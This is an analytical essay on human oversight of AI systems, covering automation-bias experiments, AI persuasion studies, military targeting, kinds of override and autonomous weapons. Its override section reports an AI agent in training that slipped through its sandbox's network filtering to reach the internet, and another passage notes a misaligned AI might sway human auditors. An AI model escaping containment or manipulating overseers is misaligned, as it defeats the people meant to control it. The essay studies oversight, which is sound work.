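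A better test would let people see for themselves that the advice is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran such a test for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025 they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which anyone could find the right answer by comparing the aircraft with a guide. When the AI disagreed with them, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. For wrong advice alone, the statistical model gives rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

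Evidence from professionals suggests a problem of similar size. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts used AI support to judge whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. They switched to the AI's answer in 67 of 560 assessments. Switching corrected a mistake in 29 of these, but in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments, the experts gave up a correct judgment. Time pressure left that rate about the same but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Workload may therefore affect the size of errors more than how often people defer to the AI, but 38 cases are too few to settle this.

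There is probably no single rate at which people defer to machines. The rates in these experiments range from about 4% to 67%, partly because they are percentages of different things. The tasks also differed greatly in how easily people could check the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

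### Advisers that argue

The studies by Tolmeijer, by Horowitz and Kahn, and by Holbrook are fairly old, and all used scripted advice. The West Point study is more recent but reused the task from the earlier survey. Unlike these simulated advisers, a current language model can produce arguments for its advice and replies to objections.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) let people get to know their adviser. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. They then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, which ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with four million deaths.

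Each cadet made a choice, read their assistant's advice to minimise total deaths, and chose again. Thirty of the 62 changed their choice, and the robot had about as much influence as the human (20 of 41 cadets changed with the robot, and 10 of 21 with the human). The cadets then received the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths. Of the thirty who had changed their choice, 28 changed it again, and about half of the thirty returned to their original choice.

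The advice contained no new facts. It may have drawn attention to a consideration a cadet had neglected, and a good reasoner should respond to that. But someone who had weighed soldiers against civilians carefully would not usually need to revise the result twice in one exercise. It seems more likely that many cadets had no settled view and went along with whatever advice they had read last. No group answered three times without advice, so we don't know how many would have changed their answers anyway.

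In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested much more capable systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. AI systems and people competed to change participants' minds across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion on British policy issues by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

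The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and it won even after the debaters had practised against it. When limited to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

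None of this directly measures how overseers behave. The participants were volunteers discussing public policy with an AI instructed to persuade them. An overseer has a professional duty, a file to check claims against, and usually an assistant with no such instructions. Knowledge helped a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI might try to influence human auditors' judgment, but they didn't test this.

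The study suggests that discussing a recommendation with the system that made it is a poor way to check it. The caseworker might ask why the software recommended stopping the payments, receive a fluent three-hundred-word answer, and come away more convinced whether or not the answer was true. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following months, but the caseworker can approve a recommendation in a moment, before the effect fades. Limiting the length of the system's replies might help and would be easy to do.

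### Twenty seconds per target

The experiments show little about the effect of rank, because none of them varied the pressure from superiors or the penalty for disagreeing. The best-known case where such pressure may have mattered is Israel's use of AI in choosing targets in Gaza.

In 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender to the magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, which shared the testimony with *The Guardian*. The officers said Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men whom it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army had approved its widespread use after checking a sample and finding it about 90% accurate. Officers were under pressure to find more targets. In earlier wars, officers discussed whether a person was a legitimate target, and a legal adviser signed off. One officer said he now spent about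 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He said he had "zero added-value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval.

The Israeli military replied that some of the claims were baseless and others reflected a misunderstanding of its rules. It said it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must independently examine each target to verify that attacking it is lawful. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the early accounts of officers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute what happened to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

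An outsider can't tell whether the officers generally examined each person independently, because one anonymous officer's habits don't show how the others worked, and a rule requiring independent examination doesn't show that it took place. If the officer's account is right, he could review fifty people in about 17 minutes. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men didn't belong on the list, and it is hard to see how anyone could have found them at that speed.

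The disagreement matters for the remedy. Training might help if officers deferred because the software seemed authoritative. But if their commanders had decided to tolerate a certain rate of error, an officer who wanted to look harder would have been resisting policy, and psychological training would not have changed that. Horowitz and Kahn mention an older case from 2003, when Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. An automated aid misidentified aircraft, but the organisation's established practice of defaulting to the automated settings also made the accidents more likely.

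### What raises inclination

Some laws require training for overseers, and the evidence that it helps is encouraging but limited. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also changed their answers more often when told that their adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when told that it was still being tested (4.6%), while matched members of the public barely distinguished between the two. The cadets don't seem to have been merely stubborn, because they didn't reject more good advice than the public did. In both groups, rejections of correct advice made up about 45% of the trials in which the AI disagreed.

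But nobody assigned people to West Point at random. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice rounds against the public's 52%, and they took the test three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues still find a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but they say they can't prove training caused it. If people with a little knowledge of AI defer to it more than people with none, as the nine-country survey suggests, an afternoon's introduction could make overseers worse. That survey compared different people, though, and didn't follow anyone through a course.

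Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists this as one way to reduce over-reliance, and Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures of this sort worked. Yet their own participants answered before the robot spoke, as did those in the aircraft experiments and the cadets with the wartime dilemma, and many abandoned their answers as soon as they met disagreement. Deciding first may help, but it clearly isn't enough when people can't check who is right.

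Forming a view before seeing the software's recommendation also takes a lot of time. A caseworker who spent five minutes on this for each of two hundred recommendations a day would need nearly seventeen hours. Her office could ask for it in one case in ten, which would take 100 minutes a day, or only where the consequences are severe. The office would then have a record of what she thought before the software influenced her, a benefit that is more certain than the effect on her thinking.

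According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. If an explanation directs the caseworker to the dates of the missed appointments, she can compare them with the letter. An explanation that the claimant's behaviour fits a pattern of non-compliance gives her nothing to check, though it may still sound convincing.

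Planted errors are deliberate mistakes mixed in with real recommendations. The case for them rests partly on a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An overseer who sees a mistake every week has a reason to keep checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early experience with a system also strongly shapes later behaviour, so the first weeks may be the best time to show people what its mistakes look like.

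Planting errors has two drawbacks. Somebody has to catch every planted error that the overseer misses, which for weapons probably means planting them only in simulations. People may also come to distrust correct advice. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification in favour of their own mistaken judgment.

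Protecting people who dissent addresses the workplace causes of deference. Psychologists have found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. Letting a recommendation stand may feel like inaction, and overriding it like action. Requiring a report for every override but nothing for an approval would further discourage overrides. An office could require the same short explanation for both, or promise not to discipline anyone for a reasoned override that turns out badly. The explanations would take time in every case, and the promise would sometimes protect people who had judged poorly. How much either would help is a guess, but both seem more promising than training for the caseworker who fears her manager.

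### Can anyone observe it, or require it?

One objection to making inclination part of control is that nobody can observe it. An inspector can test whether a stop button works, but not whether someone is willing to press it. If so, it seems pointless for a law or an employer to require inclination.

The override rate is an obvious but unreliable measure of whether someone uses their own judgment. A low rate proves nothing by itself, since the doctor who approved all 300 proposals had thought carefully about them. If the software is right 99% of the time, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that it makes no mistakes in a given hundred cases, and a perfect overseer would then have the same record as someone who approves everything. A high rate doesn't prove much either, since an overseer who knows the office counts overrides can easily produce a few.

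Planted errors give better evidence. Someone who lets half of all wrong recommendations pass has only about a one in a thousand chance of catching ten out of ten. If the overseer misses some, the office could test whether the cause was ability or inclination by giving them similar cases with no recommendation and plenty of time. A person who gets those right but approves the same mistakes at work is able to see the problem but isn't acting on it, whether from habit, workload or fear. An airline can similarly use a simulator to test a pilot's readiness to abort a landing, which nobody can observe directly.

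This works only where people agree on what counts as an error. When two patients need the same bed, there may be no wrong answer to plant, but the office can vary the recommendation instead. It shows several overseers old cases that could reasonably go either way. For each case, it tells a random half of them that the software recommends the first patient and the other half that it recommends the second. Suppose 80% choose the first patient when told the software recommends that patient, and 30% when told it recommends the other. The recommendation then changes the share choosing the first patient by 50 percentage points, so the overseers' own weighing of the case can't have much influence on the decision.

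An employer can't order people to be inclined to think for themselves, but it can require the behaviour that these tests measure and move people who repeatedly fail to other work. It would have to decide how large a gap to tolerate. The target shouldn't be zero if the software's advice is at all useful, because an overseer who was never swayed by the advice would be ignoring it.

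## The power to override and when it helps

An overseer who is willing to disagree with a system may still fail to change anything. Suppose the caseworker wants to keep paying the woman whose file contains the hospice letter. The caseworker must notice the problem in time to act. She also needs the authority to reject the recommendation and an alternative to it, such as continuing the payments or postponing the decision. The payment system must then carry out her choice. If any of these conditions isn't met, the woman loses her payments.

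A remedy for a failure at one step may do nothing for a failure at another. The drone supervisor might see the kindergarten party in time and have full authority to veto the park, but if the screen shows no other crash site, a veto lets the drone fly on towards the stadium. Showing a second site would help this supervisor much more than further training.

In an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, stopping an AI agent took much longer than noticing that it had got online. The agent, which was in training, got through a gap in the network filtering of its sandbox, a closed test environment, and sent questions to a chatbot on the public internet. According to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training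 run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

### Four kinds of override

People use the word "override" for at least four different powers:

| Kind | What the person does | What has to be true for it to help | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Blocks an output before it takes effect | The default is acceptable | She rejects "stop", so the payments continue |
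| Correction | Replaces the output with a different one | A better option exists and she can identify it | She recovers the £900 in small instalments |
| Reversal | Undoes an output that has taken effect | The harm can still be undone | The office restores the payments and pays the arrears |
| Emergency stop | Halts the system, whatever it is doing | Stopping is safe | The office suspends the software |

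A veto requires the least from the person, who only has to judge that the output is bad. But the result is only as good as the default that follows. In the simulated drone flights of Faas and colleagues, rejecting every action did not save the drone. A correction is harder because the person has to know what would be better. The drone supervisor who rejects the park could easily choose a worse site in a hurry.

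Reversing a decision allows more time for thought, but many harms remain afterwards. Paying a family the money it was owed doesn't return the flat it lost in the meantime, and nobody can reverse an air strike. An emergency stop is the bluntest of the four because it halts the good outputs along with the bad. It can also be dangerous, as when a self-driving car stops in the fast lane of a motorway.

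Having one of these powers doesn't mean having the others. A hospital might be able to switch off its bed-allocation software in a second while its doctors have no way to change which patient gets a particular bed.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, which the company described in November 2026, is a central emergency stop connected to every job in its research infrastructure that runs a model. OpenAI says the system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company designed it to keep working when other parts of the infrastructure fail, and if Control Room itself breaks down, the models also halt.

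The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop the agent, so they cover only the last step. Even with such a stop in place, the agent in the September incident would have had about 15 minutes online before anyone acknowledged the alert. How much time a faster stop would have saved after that depends on how long staff took to decide. The figure also doesn't measure anyone's ethical reasoning, since it would be the same whether the person who gave the order had weighed the matter for an hour or had panicked.

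It is often right to stop a research job first and think afterwards, because halting it usually does little more than waste computing time and delay the work. But the ability to stop a job is mechanical oversight, and a company could have an excellent way to do it without anyone there asking whether the job should run at all.

### Seeing a crash coming

A person has to see damage coming to intervene before it occurs. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, give the full account of the lunar-lander experiment that Christen and colleagues summarised. The 119 students who took part first played 30 rounds of the game themselves, and most never landed the spaceship. They then watched the first half to three-quarters of 40 recorded landing attempts, 20 by a human and 20 by an AI agent, and earned money for correctly predicting how each would end.

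The human and the AI agent had the same success rate in these recordings, but they flew differently. People tend to steady the craft above the landing pad and then bring it down, while the AI agent tended to come down outside the pad and slide across the ground into it. Participants' predictions were correct 68% of the time for the human and 58% for the AI agent. This gap was about the same whether or not participants knew who was flying, so it seems to come from the unfamiliar flying style rather than prejudice about machines.

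Always guessing "success" would have scored 60%, slightly better than the participants managed with the AI agent. This is a little unfair to them, because someone who always guesses "success" will never catch a failure. The results for the participants who knew who was flying give a better idea of what they could have done as supervisors:

| Pilot | Correct predictions when the landing succeeded | Correct predictions when it failed |
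|---|---|---|
| Human | 69.8% | 65.9% |
| AI agent | 61.6% | 54.2% |

Suppose they had taken over whenever they predicted a crash, and that taking over always saved a doomed landing and always ruined a good one. In 100 landings by the AI agent, 40 of which would fail, they would have saved about 22 and ruined about 23. With the human pilot, they would have saved about 26 and ruined about 18. On these assumptions, only supervising the human would have been worthwhile. Real interventions usually do less harm than this, since a supervisor can often abort a landing and try again.

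Participants didn't notice the difference, so they had no reason to ask for more help with the AI agent than with the human. Their estimates of their own accuracy were close to the truth for the AI agent and slightly too low for the human, so they weren't generally overconfident.

Participants who played the game better did not predict any better, though they thought they did. A landing rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with an estimate of their own accuracy about 2 points higher. This fits poorly with Vallor's view that people earn the authority to overrule software by making similar decisions themselves. But thirty rounds of an unfamiliar game are hardly enough to make anyone an expert, and participants didn't find out whether their predictions were right. A supervisor who saw how each landing ended might well learn to interpret the AI agent's odd approach.

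### Fixing 30 and spoiling 95

Even a reviewer who is good at spotting errors can make the results worse, because people also see errors that aren't there. Suppose the welfare office's software recommends stopping payments in 1,000 cases and is right in 950 of them. These numbers are invented. The only options are "stop" and "continue", so rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right result. A reviewer overrides 60% of the software's errors and 10% of its correct recommendations:

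- Errors fixed: 0.60 × 50 = 30
- Correct recommendations spoiled: 0.10 × 950 = 95
- Right decisions at the end: 950 + 30 − 95 = 885

The reviewer is six times as likely to override an error as a correct recommendation, so she has some ability to tell them apart. But there are 19 times as many correct recommendations as errors, so her overrides lower accuracy from 95% to 88.5%. To break even, she could wrongly override at most 30 of the 950 correct recommendations, or about 3.2%.

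More generally, if the software is right in a share *a* of cases and the reviewer overrides a share *h* of its errors, the break-even rate of mistaken overrides is *h*(1 − *a*)/*a*, which falls quickly as the software improves. The table keeps *h* at 60%, and its last column assumes that each error she fixes is four times as serious as each one she introduces by overriding a correct recommendation.

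| Accuracy of the software | Break-even rate, equal gravity | Break-even rate, errors four times as grave |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 60% |
| 95% | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 0.24% |

The same reviewer would improve the results of software that was right 80% of the time, because she would fix 120 errors and spoil 80 correct recommendations.

The last column matters because a count of right answers treats all mistakes alike. Wrongly stopping a family's payments may leave them unable to buy food, while wrongly continuing them costs the office some money. If a wrongful stop is four times as grave, the software's 50 wrongful stops do 50 × 4 = 200 units of harm. With the reviewer, there are 20 wrongful stops and 95 wrongful payments, which do 20 × 4 + 95 = 175 units. By this measure she reduces the total harm, even though fewer decisions are right.

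A similar rule applies to a single case. Let *p* be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, and let *w* be how many times worse it is to accept a wrong recommendation than to override a correct one. Overriding is worthwhile when *wp* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* > 1/(1 + *w*). If both mistakes are equally bad, the reviewer should override only when she thinks the software is more likely wrong than right. If a wrongful stop is four times as bad, she needs only more than a one-in-five chance that the software is wrong. Of her 125 overrides, 30 (24%) were justified, which is enough if a wrongful stop is four times as bad but too few if the mistakes are equally bad.

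A mistaken override can also deserve more weight than a mistaken acceptance. If software recommends a biopsy and a doctor wrongly cancels it, the patient could die, so canceling it should require strong justification. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake, and this is an ethical judgment. The reviewer would seem careless to a manager who counts only right answers, even though she is doing the job well by her own standard.

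More options usually make overriding less effective. If there were three options and the reviewer could only guess between the other two after rejecting an error, she would fix about 15 errors instead of 30, and her break-even rate would fall to about 1.6%.

### Teams of people and AI

Experiments suggest that losses of this kind are common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did the same task. To compare results across tasks, the paper expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' *g*.

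People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (−0.27) in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as most overseers do. Tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, though it could be due to chance.

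The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from one earlier study, which used the same design and equally accurate AI for three tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
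|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, people and the AI together got 17 more pictures per hundred right than the AI alone, so people must have fixed at least 17 of its 27 errors per hundred. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This is only a hypothesis, and better lunar-lander players were not better at judging other pilots. The results may differ because checking a bird's label is almost the same task as labelling the bird, while watching a spaceship is quite different from flying one.

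These experiments date from mid-2023 or earlier, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. The AI is probably now better than the person at many more tasks, and the arithmetic above suggests that overriding it would do more harm in those cases. People may also have become better at working with AI, which would reduce that harm. The results varied enormously between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers with less at stake than a caseworker.

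More basically, researchers can score a decision only if people agree on the right answer, a limit that also applies to Arkin's comparison of soldiers and machines. If a doctor overrides the software because she thinks it gave too little weight to a patient's earlier suffering, no experiment of this sort could count that as an improvement. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence about catching factual errors but weak evidence about overrides based on ethical reasoning.

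The losses may also partly reflect how researchers designed the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a later reanalysis of the same studies, found that most had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether they had been right. It also found tentative evidence that results were better in studies with such feedback. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with gains when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't. The studies also differed in other ways, so experiments that vary the feedback directly would be more convincing.

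Still, the finding makes sense, because an explanation can't teach people when to trust the software if they never learn whether it was right. The caseworker usually doesn't find out, because a claimant whose payments she stops may disappear from her screen. Her office could at least tell her how appeals against her decisions turned out.

Another option is to divide the work in advance. In over 95% of the AI systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts beforehand, and their average gain was small (*g* = 0.22) and could easily be due to chance.

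### Ben Green's criticism

Policies that require human oversight often assume that people can do what participants in these experiments did badly. Ben Green and Amba Kak raised this objection in a 2021 article, *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to Harm*. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, summarises the worry that we can't expect people to oversee these systems meaningfully, because organisations build them to do things that people can't do.

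The power to override can give false comfort if it makes a bad system easier to adopt. Welfare officials might hesitate to let unreliable software stop people's payments, but they may feel much better about it once a caseworker has to approve each decision, even if nobody has checked whether she can catch the software's mistakes.

This criticism is strongest where an organisation bought the AI because it outperforms the staff who will check it. It is weaker where people have knowledge the software lacks, as when the caseworker recognises what a letter from a hospice means. In some of the experiments, people outperformed the AI, and in those the two together did better than either alone.

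The criticism does establish that the office should have evidence before it relies on her. It could test its reviewers on old cases with known outcomes, and measure how often they override errors and how often they override correct recommendations. The office would then know whether 10% or 2% was the more realistic rate of mistaken overrides. In the example where both kinds of error are equally serious, a 10% rate means a net loss of 65 right decisions in a thousand, while a 2% rate means a net gain of 11.

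### When overriding costs accuracy

Suppose the office runs this test and finds that its reviewers do more harm than good, even when wrongful stops are weighted more heavily. Should the reviewers keep the power to override?

Davidovic argues that the answer depends on what human control is for. If the purpose is safety, evidence alone should determine whether a person has the final say, supervises, or controls only the decision to deploy the system. On that view, the office should take away the power to override. But people also want human control for other reasons, such as protecting dignity, letting those affected challenge a decision, and maintaining trust in institutions.

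#### Dignity

Davidovic notes that, on most accounts of dignity, a human must be the final link in a decision to kill. There may be similar reasons to want a person to decide about end-of-life care or the distribution of medical resources, even when accuracy isn't at stake. The argument is most persuasive when respecting dignity doesn't make decisions less accurate. It becomes harder to accept as more accuracy is lost, because a patient who loses a bed to a mistaken override may take little comfort in knowing that a person made the decision.

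The argument also can't justify every arrangement with an override. If dignity requires someone to consider the patient's case, a doctor who clears each file in ten seconds doesn't meet that requirement, however effective her override is. So people who defend the power on grounds of dignity have reason to accept the broad conception, which requires the person to think about the case.

#### Legitimacy

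For decisions by public bodies, a better argument may be that the people affected should be able to challenge them. Davidovic's example is parole, where prisoners may need to understand a risk score well enough to dispute it, even if the score is accurate on average. The challenge is pointless unless someone has the power to change the result.

This doesn't require anyone to review every case. Suppose the welfare reviewer sees only the cases that claimants appeal. Of the 50 people whose payments the software wrongly stops, 40 appeal, and so do 60 of the other 950. At her usual rates, she fixes 24 errors and spoils 6 correct decisions, so 968 of the 1,000 decisions end up right. That is better than the software alone, and much better than having her check everything. The numbers are again invented, and the result depends on whether the people harmed by errors appeal. A woman caring for someone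 in a hospice may be too exhausted to fill in the form, so the office would also need to look for such cases itself.

Davidovic also describes cases in which only the appearance of control matters, but doesn't say whether that is a good reason to give humans control. A human backup in a self-driving vehicle might make pedestrians trust the vehicle more, even if the backup has no measurable effect on safety. This seems a poor reason to give anyone an override, because it works only as long as the public believes the backup makes the vehicle safer, which is close to the false comfort that Green and Kak object to.

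#### Rare catastrophes

A reviewer who lowers the average accuracy of decisions may still be worth having if she can prevent a rare catastrophe. In the example where all errors are equally serious, the reviewer reduces the number of right decisions by 65 per thousand, or 650 in every 10,000. Suppose that one recommendation in 10,000 would cause a catastrophe and that she would catch it 60% of the time. Her review then does more good than harm if the catastrophe is worse than 650/0.6, or about 1,080, ordinary mistakes. Errors that serious may never arise in a welfare office but could easily arise in an air defence unit.

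The 60% catch rate is the weak point, because people who have watched a system work well for years may stop looking closely, and a catastrophe may not resemble the errors they have learned to spot. If the reviewer would catch a catastrophe only 5% of the time, it would have to be worse than 13,000 ordinary mistakes for the power to override to help overall. Overrides can also cause catastrophes. An air defence crew that wrongly rejected a correct identification of an airliner could kill everyone on board.

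The possibility of a catastrophe is therefore a better argument for an emergency stop than for letting someone reconsider every output. The office could let its reviewers suspend the software at any time but restrict routine overrides to appeals and other selected cases. Suspension is particularly useful against systematic errors, because software that misreads one hospice letter will probably misread the next. Mistakes are more likely to vary when different reviewers read the letters.

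Restricting overrides too far removes a source of information about the software. If five caseworkers each reject a recommendation to stop a bereaved claimant's payments, the office has a reason to investigate the software, and correcting the fault could prevent hundreds of later errors. The calculation with 30 fixes and 95 spoiled recommendations leaves out this benefit. To keep it, an office could let caseworkers record objections to any recommendation and send them to someone with the power to suspend the software. This would work for payments, which the office can restore, but not for a weapon whose first mistake kills someone before anyone can object.

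## Whether control must be exercised while the system acts

The sharpest dispute over the broad conception is whether people can have meaningful control over a system if they do all their ethical reasoning before it acts, as someone must when launching a weapon that nobody can recall. Some people think that someone must be able to reason and override the system while it is acting. Others think that careful earlier decisions about where and how to use the system can count as control. The answer also matters for Lucy's car, whose engineers made all their decisions long before it took control back from her.

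### Control over individual attacks

Article 36 asked in 2013 for human control over individual attacks, and Human Rights Watch later said that controlling the overall operation isn't enough. The best argument for requiring control over individual attacks is that circumstances change after launch, and only a person who is still involved can respond.

Amoroso and Tamburrini describe Israel's Harpy NG as a weapon that can fly over an area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radars and attacking them without further instructions. Much could change in that time. Suppose the only radar in the area stands in an empty field, so a commander judges that attacking it would be proportionate and launches the Harpy. Four hours later, the enemy drives the radar up to a hospital. Nobody has judged whether an attack there would be proportionate, and the Harpy has little ability to tell the two situations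 apart.

However well a commander reasons before ordering an attack, the judgment is more likely to become outdated as time passes. Suppose, for illustration, that in any ten minutes there is a 1% chance of something happening that would make a conscientious commander call off the attack. The chance is then about 6% over an hour and 42% over nine hours (1 − 0.99⁵⁴).

Amoroso and Tamburrini make the point more precise with a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. The outcome can be a probability, so the definition leaves room for some risk. But she has to be confident that the battlefield will resemble the one she has in mind. Such confidence may be reasonable in a desert, but much less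 so in a city where soldiers, civilians and other autonomous systems all react to one another.

They use this argument against the Dutch government's view that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Planning may be enough for a fixed target whose location is known. It helps much less with targets that appear during the mission, because the state still owes civilians a duty of care but no longer has anyone who can act on it.

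The British Brimstone missile gives this position some practical support. An early version could only search for targets by itself. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser. But one air force's caution in a war fought among civilians doesn't show that the same rule makes sense for a tank battle in open country.

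### A ban in disguise?

Wood argues that requiring human control over individual attacks would in effect ban autonomous weapons, because nobody would be allowed to use one as intended if a person had to take part in every engagement. The requirement would also rule out systems that few people object to, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles. It could even rule out a shell that scatters several warheads, if each warhead counts as a separate attack.

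The charge is only partly fair. Human Rights Watch says openly, as Wood acknowledges, that only a ban can guarantee meaningful control. Article 36's original requirements did not include the power to stop an attack, so they would allow a missile that nobody can recall.

Whether a commander controls an individual attack depends largely on what counts as one attack. Wood points out that in the law of war the term can cover a larger, concerted effort. If a mission against a column of tanks is one attack, the commander who plans and launches it does control an individual attack. But requiring control over individual attacks rules out less when the term is read more broadly, because a nine-hour search for radars could then be one attack too.

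### Limits set in advance

Wood proposes that people can control an off-the-loop weapon through the limits they set before launch. Some limits come from the hardware. A weapon that carries a single grenade can't bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. People can also restrict where the weapon operates and make it switch itself off after an hour. They can specify the type of target, require several sensors to agree before it fires, and give it a list of markings that identify what it must never strike.

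His main example is an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Using it in farming country by day would be reckless. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from farmland, or use it there only at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still out. Adding a camera might allow its use where tanks and tractors mix.

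Wood uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. Wood thinks meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop. They must also be competent, meaning they know the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. He therefore excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, whose behaviour could change after someone has set the limits.

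Like Horowitz and Scharre, Wood objects that requiring control while a weapon acts would count against fire-and-forget missiles, and he adds long-range artillery and anti-tank mines. Missiles and shells usually land within minutes, but mines can stay active for years. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, largely because they go on killing civilians long after a war ends. Wood accepts that a longer delay calls for greater precautions, but denies that it inherently undermines control. That seems right for a delay of an hour, but it is hard to imagine what precautions would be adequate for ten years.

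### Extending the will or offloading it

Wood calls a system "will-extending" if it carries out what its user has decided. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do it. Each armoured vehicle it hits is one the soldier meant to destroy. If the weapon also hits a bulldozer by mistake, and the soldier knew of that risk and took precautions, Wood still regards the weapon as under meaningful human control.

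With a "will-offloading" system, the user hands over the decision itself. Wood's main example is AI decision support, where software recommends targets and a human formally decides. The recommendation comes first and frames everything the person thinks afterwards. People who trust the software more than themselves may end up as what Wood calls "meat-robots pressing buttons". He grants that good design and training can prevent this.

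An analyst in the loop may therefore have less control than a commander whose weapon is off the loop. This fits the broad conception well, because the commander has to think about bystanders, timing and the weapon's defects in advance, knowing she can't correct anything later. Wood still requires ethical reasoning but not the power to override after launch, although the commander can change or cancel the plan until then.

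But whether a system extends or offloads the will depends on the user as well as the machine. A busy commander might reuse last week's settings, or accept whatever area and time limit the planning software suggests. She would be offloading her will in the policy loop. Wood is too optimistic in saying that genuine decision-making lies "squarely and obviously" with the person planning the attack. Planners, as much as the caseworker, need to be inclined to use their own judgment.

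### Understanding and shaping outcomes

DiNapoli takes a position between the two sides. He defines human control of a system as generally meaningful if a human keeps "the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". He rejects a general requirement that someone be able to intervene, which three of the four early definitions included. One of his reasons is that it conflicts with existing practice, since at least 30 states use autonomous or semi-autonomous defences.

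DiNapoli includes understanding because control can otherwise be an illusion. An analyst might shape an AI platform's list of ten priority targets by wording her request very carefully. But if even the developers don't understand how the platform produces the list, he says there is no meaningful control. The analyst doesn't need to read the code, just as a soldier can fire a mortar without studying Newton's laws.

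People can exercise this control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors. The less they are involved in one role, the more they must be involved in another. DiNapoli compares this to a father walking through a park with his own four-year-old and a neighbour's. He trusts his own child to stop at the road when told, because he has spent years teaching her. He hasn't taught the neighbour's child, so he hurries ahead in case he has to grab the child's hand.

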